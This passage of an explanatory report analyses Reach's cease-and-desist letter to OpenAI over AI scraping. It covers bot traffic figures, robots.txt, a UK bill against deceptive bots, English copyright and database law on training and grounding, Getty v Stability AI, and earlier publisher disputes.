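The number of visits isn't the number of articles copied. Trusted Reviews has been running since 2003 and would have had to publish nearly 190 articles a day to reach 1.6 million. OpenAI's bots must have fetched many pages repeatedly or opened many addresses that weren't articles. The figure also covers only one day on one site, and a site owner is more likely to talk to a journalist after an unusual surge in visits.

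The number of clicks is uncertain too. Analytics software often recognises a visitor from ChatGPT by a tag in the link. *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* (Southern, 2026) reports that several sets of data showed a sharp fall in such visitors in October 2026, which analysts traced to links that opened without the tag. The Trusted Reviews count is older, so that fault may not have affected it. Even if the true number of clicks was ten times the count, OpenAI's bots would have made more than 500 visits for each click.

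Over 11 days in September 2026, Newswire, a small site, recorded 12,396 requests from AI bots and 194 visits from people using AI assistants. That is about 64 requests per visit for all AI companies together. The ratio at Trusted Reviews was about 80 times higher, so Reach can't predict its own ratio from either site.

The ratio is a crude measure of whether the exchange is fair. A training visit can't produce a click, because no user is waiting for an answer, while a single search visit might lead to thousands of clicks or none. Visits by ChatGPT-User are a better guide, because each one starts with a user's question. If 1,000 of those visits produced only five clicks, a publisher could fairly complain that ChatGPT was giving readers what they wanted without sending them to its site.

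News UK's figures cover bots of every kind. About a fifth of its traffic over six months was non-human, and it blocked around a third of that, or 6% of the total, as malicious. Jackson said the share had been higher before the company installed new protection. News UK's parent, News Corp, licenses articles to OpenAI, so News UK presumably welcomes some visits from OpenAI.

There is no comparable public count for Reach. Its sites carry far more articles than Trusted Reviews, and breaking news gives bots a reason to return often, so the number could well be large. At an invented rate of a penny per page view, 300 clicks a day from ChatGPT would earn a Reach site £3. At that level of traffic, a publisher would lose very little revenue by blocking OpenAI.

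### OpenAI's case

OpenAI can fairly say that it gives publishers more control than many companies that scrape their sites. It names its bots, states their purposes, publishes their addresses and has separate rules for training and search. In the 2024 position paper, OpenAI said it had pioneered using robots.txt to refuse AI uses, and that other developers had followed. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, which announced the shared signal, OpenAI promises that its existing controls will remain.

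ChatGPT also sends some readers to its sources, though not many. In *Meta's AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests*, Cawley (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for 88% of visits from AI products in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's bots made nine billion requests that quarter and sent no visitors back. On 7 May, visits from ChatGPT to other websites jumped by 157% and stayed at the new level. But Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*, found that more of the clicks were going to companies' home pages. He argues that publishers supply the credibility that makes ChatGPT's recommendations worth clicking.

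The argument for exempting ChatGPT-User from robots.txt is a decent one. Site owners use the file mainly to guide programs that crawl the web on their own, and nobody expects a person's browser to check it. If a reader pastes in the address of the strike story and asks for an explanation, ChatGPT is doing roughly what a browser does.

The comparison with a browser is weaker when the user only asks about trains, because the software then chooses the Mirror for them. A browser would also show the user the Mirror's advertisements. OpenAI could answer much of this objection by obeying robots.txt whenever its software picks the page, and ignoring the file only when a user supplies the address.

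The opt-outs also leave the work to the publisher, which has to learn each bot's name and can refuse only future visits to its own site. OpenAI can't ask every website in the world for permission, but it could ask a publisher the size of Reach, which is easy to find and has now written to OpenAI.

### A ban on deceptive bots

On 16 October 2026, three days after Reach announced its Google deal, senior figures from eight national newspapers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a law against deceptive AI bots. The signatories include the editors of two Reach titles, Geoff Maynard of the Express and Neil McIntosh of the Daily Record (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*).

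Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, introduced the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill in June with the support of the News Media Association, the newspapers' trade body. Anyone running a bot that visits UK websites would have to declare who they are, how to contact them and what they want the content for, such as search or AI training. The official description of the bill's scope also includes a register of operators (UK Parliament, *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill*, 2026). The campaign for the bill followed a similar effort in New York state, according to Tobitt's *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (2026).

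InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites* reports a claim by the bill's supporters that bots now outnumber people online and that 99% of bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. News UK, whose publishers signed the letter, found that people still made up about four-fifths of its traffic, and it blocked only a third of the bots. The web as a whole may well have a worse bot problem than a well-defended newspaper site, but "unverifiable" could also cover many harmless programs.

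The bill would probably change little about OpenAI's own crawlers, which already disclose most of what it would require. The PoliticsHome opinion article *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026) compares scrapers to unmarked vans whose drivers break into a warehouse and sell what they find. That comparison fits third-party scrapers better than OpenAI's crawlers, which identify themselves. Dicker named ten companies whose bots visit Trusted Reviews, including Bright Data and Exa, and Ponsford wrote that they appear to sell content on to AI companies. If these operators had to register, a publisher could refuse every unregistered bot and might learn more about how its articles reach AI companies.

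An operator that disguises its bots may not register, particularly if it is based abroad. Publishers would also still have to block bots and negotiate with AI companies themselves, because the bill requires disclosure but not payment. The signatories hope that AI companies will be more willing to pay once they can no longer get articles anonymously.

A private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP instead of the government, rarely becomes law unless ministers at least tolerate it. According to the UK Parliament record, this one is at second reading in the House of Commons, the first debate on a bill's principles, which was due on the day of the letter. It would still need detailed scrutiny and a final vote in the Commons, and then approval by the Lords. Burnham could make such a law more likely by adopting the bill or introducing a similar one.

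## What can a cease-and-desist letter to OpenAI achieve?

A cease-and-desist letter can open a negotiation and make some later court claims a little stronger, but it can't force OpenAI to do anything. If Reach sued in England, a claim about the articles ChatGPT now uses to answer British users would probably have a better chance than one about training, because OpenAI may have trained its models entirely abroad.

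### What the letter does in law

Only a court can order OpenAI to stop. It would do so by granting an injunction, and it can fine a company that disobeys one. Ignoring a cease-and-desist letter is not in itself illegal, though it may cost the company money later.

After receiving the letter, OpenAI can no longer say it didn't know Reach objected. A claim over direct copying doesn't depend on that knowledge, because copying can infringe copyright even if the copier meant no harm. But somebody who deals in infringing copies is liable only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the copies were infringing. Courts can also award extra damages for flagrant infringement, and copying that continues after a detailed complaint looks more flagrant.

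English courts expect the two sides to write to each other before a claim begins. The claimant explains its case and what it wants, and the defendant replies, normally within 14 days in a simple dispute and three months in a very complex one. Both sides should also exchange key documents and consider settling. A judge can make a party that skipped these steps pay more of the legal costs. A dispute over AI training would be near the complex end, so if Reach wrote in October, a reply in January might still be on time. If the letter said little more than "stop scraping our sites", Reach would probably have to write again before suing.

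The letter doesn't pause the time limit for suing. A publisher generally has six years from each act of copying to start a claim. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of 2020, so it is probably already too late to sue over the copying behind that model, unless OpenAI deliberately concealed it. With every month of correspondence, another month of old copying passes the time limit, although the two companies could agree to pause it while they talk.

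Sending the letter carried little legal risk. English law lets a business sue over groundless threats of patent, trade mark or design litigation, but not over threats of copyright litigation. OpenAI's lawyers will know that Reach risked little by sending the letter, and may give it less weight as a result.

### The next moves

OpenAI could stop its bots from visiting Reach's sites and lose very little. That might disappoint Reach, because North has asked for a "value exchange", and a publisher whose pages disappear from ChatGPT gets no fee and loses the few clicks it had.

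OpenAI could also offer a licence, deny that it has broken the law, or not reply. If it refused to talk, Reach could ask the High Court to make it disclose documents before a claim starts. The court can do this where the two companies would probably be parties to the case and early disclosure would help to settle it or save costs. Such an order could give Reach training records that it can't get from its own server logs. But judges don't like speculative requests for documents, so Reach would need some decent evidence first.

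Reach could ask for a temporary injunction to stop the scraping until trial. It would have to explain why money couldn't compensate it later, which is harder to argue because it has spent the year asking for payment. It would also have to explain the delay, since it was reportedly considering legal action in March.

The loser of an English case normally pays much of the winner's costs. The Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, a branch of the High Court for smaller disputes, caps damages at £500,000 and normally caps the costs a loser must pay at £60,000 for the stage that decides liability. Reach could afford those costs. The court would suit a narrow claim, such as one about fifty articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, but a judge would almost certainly send a claim about how OpenAI trained its models to the main High Court.

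### Copyright: training and grounding

Reach hasn't published the grounds for its letter. Any British news publisher could bring the claims below, and Reach may be relying on all, some or none of them.

| Claim | Over training | Over grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Copying articles | Good in principle, if the copying took place in the UK | Easier to locate in the UK, but an answer may take only facts |
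| Dealing in an infringing AI model | Failed in the High Court in 2025, now under appeal | Not relevant |
| Database right | Same problem of place | Possible if OpenAI takes small parts repeatedly |
| Breach of website terms | Place matters less, but OpenAI must have accepted the terms | The same, with better evidence from server logs |

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work, and storing it electronically counts as copying. The right covers any "substantial part" of the work, which can be short. In a 2009 case about press cuttings, the European Union's top court held that 11 words could be enough if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

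To train a model on the Mirror's train strike story, OpenAI has to store a copy of it. That would infringe copyright in the UK unless OpenAI had permission or could use an exception.

One exception allows temporary copies. The copy must be transient or incidental, be essential to a technical process, have no economic significance of its own, and serve only to pass data through a network or enable a lawful use. Copies held briefly in a chip's memory during training might be transient, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Copyright and AI* describes their status as a legal grey area. OpenAI would still have to defend a collection of articles that it kept for months, because that is not transient.

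Another exception allows text and data mining, which means analysing works by computer to find patterns. It covers only non-commercial research by someone with lawful access to the work. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, so it would struggle to qualify. It couldn't use copies a university made under the exception either, because passing them on infringes copyright unless the copyright owner permits it.

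The temporary-copies exception suits grounding better. OpenAI's software may fetch the strike story, give the text to the model and discard it seconds later. In a 2013 dispute between newspapers and customers of Meltwater, a media-monitoring service, the UK Supreme Court held that the exception covered the copies a computer makes on screen and in its cache when somebody reads a web page. The EU's top court agreed the following year. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is reading the page for its user. A publisher could reply that OpenAI makes a commercial product out of what it reads, which gives the copy economic significance. If OpenAI keeps the page to answer later questions, the copy probably isn't temporary.

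Whether ChatGPT's answer infringes copyright is a separate question from whether OpenAI's copying of the article does. Copyright protects the Mirror's wording but not the fact that drivers will strike on Friday. If ChatGPT states the day and the train lines in its own words, the user may have no reason to visit the Mirror, and the Mirror may have no copyright claim over the answer. If ChatGPT repeats two of the paper's paragraphs, the Mirror has a much better claim. OpenAI could still try to rely on the exceptions for quotation and for reporting current events, which require it to credit the source and take no more than is fair. Publishers mostly complain about losing readers, and copyright law doesn't protect them from that as such.

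European law may become more helpful to Reach. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's top court suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court doesn't have to follow its adviser. If it rules against Google, Irish courts would have to follow the ruling but British courts would not, so it could help Reach's Irish titles first.

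### Where the copying happened

The 1988 Act applies to acts in the United Kingdom. Suppose the Mirror's server in London sends the strike story to a crawler in Iowa, and OpenAI trains a model on it in Texas. OpenAI has made its copies in America, so it probably hasn't infringed British copyright, even though a British reporter wrote the story for a British newspaper.

Grounding is easier to connect to Britain, because ChatGPT has users there and OpenAI sells them subscriptions. If ChatGPT shows a user in Leeds a substantial part of the strike story, the Mirror can argue that OpenAI has communicated the newspaper's work to the British public, wherever the servers are.

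An English court can also hear some claims under foreign copyright law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 in a case about *Star Wars* stormtrooper helmets. Reach could ask an English judge to apply American law to training that took place in the United States, but OpenAI could raise the American defence of fair use, as it could if Reach sued there. American courts can award fixed damages for each work without proof of loss, but only if the owner registered the work with the US Copyright Office in good time. A British publisher may well not have registered its articles.

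### Getty Images v Stability AI

The location of the training badly weakened the leading British case on AI training. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion. Although Stability is based in London, Getty accepted by the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty abandoned its claims over training and over the images the model produced, and that its database right claim fell away with them.

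Getty was left with a claim for secondary infringement. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* describes such claims as aimed at dealings in infringing goods further down the supply chain. The typical case is a shop that imports pirated DVDs. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "article" that people imported by downloading it in Britain, and that it was an "infringing copy" because making it there would have infringed Getty's copyright. As Slaughter and May point out, Getty did not argue that the model contained copies of its photographs.

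On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this claim. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, like software, but held that a model that doesn't store or reproduce copyright works is not an infringing copy of them. Getty won only a limited point about trade marks.

The judge did not decide whether training a model in the UK infringes copyright. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she had wording added to her order to make clear that the court hadn't ruled on the abandoned training claim. So OpenAI can't cite the case as permission to train on British newspapers.

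In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question she said has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) says that the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026. No judgment had come to light by early December. Popple and Acton (2026), both lawyers, note that the court will not consider whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of the works.

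If Getty wins, a developer could no longer avoid British copyright just by training a model abroad and then distributing it in the UK. That might be of limited help to Reach, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, whereas people can download Stable Diffusion. A publisher would therefore still have to show that OpenAI had brought a model into the UK. The argument would be simpler for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download.

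If Getty loses, a publisher could argue that a language model is different because it can sometimes repeat its training data word for word. A Munich court accepted a similar argument a week after the Getty judgment, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. To use this argument, the Mirror would need examples of a model repeating the paper's articles without looking them up, and these are harder to find for a strike story than for a famous song.

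### Database right and website terms

Database right protects a collection rather than the items in it. It applies only if the owner has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's top court held that money spent creating the contents doesn't count. So Reach might not be able to rely on what it pays reporters to write articles, but it could probably rely on what it spends on organising its archive.

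Copying the whole archive for training would take a substantial part of the database, but database right has the same geographical limit that defeated Getty. ChatGPT takes only a tiny part when it fetches one strike story for grounding. Taking small parts can also infringe the right if it is repeated and systematic and unreasonably harms the owner's interests. A server log with thousands of visits by ChatGPT-User would be useful evidence of repeated taking.

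A contract claim avoids two weaknesses of copyright. A publisher's terms can apply wherever OpenAI stores its copy, and they can restrict the use of facts as well as wording. But the publisher has to show that OpenAI agreed to its terms. A person who clicks "I accept" normally makes a contract, but it is much less certain that a company does so when its crawler fetches a page with a link to the terms at the bottom.

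Reach's letter could significantly strengthen a contract claim against OpenAI. If it enclosed Reach's website terms and said that further visits would count as acceptance, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know about them. OpenAI could still reply that it never agreed, and that a website owner can't create a contract merely by announcing one. The claim would also cover only visits made after OpenAI knew of the terms, so it would help far more with current grounding and future training than with old models. A contract binds only its parties, so Reach couldn't use its terms against OpenAI over a copy that came from Common Crawl.

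Even a publisher that proved a breach would normally have to prove its loss. At a hypothetical rate of a penny per page view, one lost visit to the strike story would cost the publisher a penny.

### A £500 bill for each article

Some publishers have tried to avoid this problem by fixing a price in advance. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reported in June that 31 UK websites had adopted "search-only contracts". The Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, wrote the contract and offers it free. It lets search engines list a page but forbids AI companies from copying and reusing it, and typically sets a charge of £500 per article. A publisher can link to the contract from robots.txt.

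The publisher questions a chatbot until the answers show that the AI company has used one of the publisher's articles, then sends an invoice. If the company doesn't pay, the publisher can start a county court claim online for about £50, usually without a lawyer. If the publisher wins and still isn't paid, it can send bailiffs to the company's British offices.

The method is cheap, but each step has a weakness. If a chatbot's answer includes details from the strike story, they may have come from another newspaper, or from a copy made before the contract existed. The online service requires the defendant to have an address in England or Wales. OpenAI has a London office, but it could argue that its American parent company runs the crawlers and is the proper defendant.

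The bill could also be too large to enforce. English courts won't enforce a charge for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, partly because prominent signs had warned drivers and the operator had a legitimate reason to deter them. A publisher could similarly argue that a £500 charge deters scraping. But Trusted Reviews, which has adopted the contract, was still receiving about 200,000 scrapes a day, according to Ponsford, and at £500 each the bill would be £100m a day. A judge would be more likely to accept a bill for a few carefully documented articles.

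The small claims limit is generally £10,000, which covers 20 articles at £500 each. If OpenAI didn't respond to a claim, the publisher could win by default. That would embarrass OpenAI, but a county court judgment doesn't bind other courts. OpenAI could settle one claim for £500, but doing so often would give other UK websites a reason to send invoices.

Two publishing trade bodies support the contracts. No payment or judgment under one has come to light.

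### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's main legal defence is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. In a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI wrote that fair use had driven "innovation that benefits everyone" and accused The New York Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the post collected excerpts from 20 supporting court briefs. In one, a technology trade association argued that developers analyse works in training and don't copy them for people to consume.

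The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to decide central questions without a trial. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both counts could be right, because the first measures what ChatGPT repeats and the second measures what OpenAI copied.

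The American government filed a brief on 1 September supporting OpenAI's view that training is fair use, according to Richer's *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times’ copyright case* (2026). The news organisations asked the judge in October not to accept that view, and by early November he had not ruled. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) notes that a trial may follow.

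The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It asked the court for permission to argue that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. Its argument is useful to a publisher like Reach because Wikimedia has no newspaper business and still thinks that use is harder to defend than training.

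An American ruling won't bind an English judge, and Britain has no general fair use defence, only exceptions for listed purposes such as quotation, criticism and reporting current events. OpenAI nonetheless told a House of Lords committee, in evidence published in early 2024, that it believed copyright law does not forbid training. It also said that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Necessity isn't a defence to infringement, so if training does infringe, that second claim is an argument for changing the law.

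OpenAI would probably argue first that it trained its models outside the UK. It could add that the models don't contain Reach's articles, that ChatGPT's answers mostly convey facts, and that Reach could have blocked its crawlers. The first argument is its strongest defence to a claim over training, but it would do little to help OpenAI defend a ChatGPT answer in Leeds that repeats half of the strike story.

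### Government policy

The government had favoured letting AI developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. In March 2026 it dropped that preference and said it needed to do more work before choosing a long-term approach. It also announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, including what developers should disclose about their training data.

In August the government repeated this position in reply to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose the copyright works used in training. The government said it was considering the idea but would not change copyright law until it was confident that the changes were workable and would support creative businesses, AI companies and the wider economy. That condition is hard to meet because those groups have disagreed for years.

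By October it was unclear which minister was in charge. In *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter dated the day Reach announced its Google deal, culture committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked who was now responsible and when the review would appear.

For now, Reach would have to rely on the 1988 Act. A disclosure duty could help it considerably by letting it learn what OpenAI trained on without first suing. But if Reach waits for one, the six-year limit will rule out more of its claims over older copying.

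### What followed earlier demands

Other publishers have written to AI companies or sued them, with mixed results:

| Dispute | What followed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times' letter to Perplexity, October 2024 | The Times sued in December 2025 | Lawsuit |
| Mumsnet's complaint to OpenAI, 2024 | Mumsnet announced legal action that July | Legal action, with no known outcome |
| US publishers' letter to Common Crawl, June 2026 | No known lawsuit or settlement | Public silence |
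| Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI | A commercial agreement in 2026 | Deal, on undisclosed terms |
| The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, 2023 | Both sides asked the judge to rule | Undecided |

In its letter, The Times told Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, to stop using the newspaper's articles. Perplexity replied publicly that it was indexing pages, not training a foundation model on them, and that nobody owns the copyright in facts. OpenAI could make much the same argument about grounding. The Times waited 14 months before suing, so a year without a lawsuit after Reach's letter wouldn't prove that Reach had given up.

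Mumsnet, a British discussion site for parents, is the closest precedent for Reach. It complained that OpenAI had scraped its content in breach of the site's terms, and announced legal action after licensing talks failed. In June 2026, Tobitt still listed it among the organisations suing OpenAI. If Mumsnet had won or been paid publicly, Reach could have cited it as a useful example in its letter.

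*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop scraping the trade body's members' protected content and remove what it already had. Digital Content Next also questioned whether Common Crawl was respecting the instructions of the many publishers that had already opted out. Even full compliance would not affect models already trained on the archive.

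Folha had already sued OpenAI and signed with Google, so it had a court case and another source of AI income to support it in negotiations. Its agreement with OpenAI probably involves money, since Tobitt calls it a commercial deal, but no fee is public. It is also unclear whether OpenAI agreed because it feared losing in court or simply because it wanted Brazilian news.

These disputes are a poor guide to Reach's chances because they aren't a representative sample. A publisher that sends a letter and quietly gets a licence has little reason to mention the letter, and its contract may forbid it to. One that gets no answer may prefer not to say so. The public hears mainly about publishers that want attention or end up in court, and Tobitt counted only about a dozen claims against OpenAI between the end of 2023 and June 2026. The most prominent claimant, The New York Times, also has far more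 to spend on lawyers than Reach. OpenAI has not published how many letters it has received or what it did about each, so nobody can use its figures to estimate how often a letter leads to payment.
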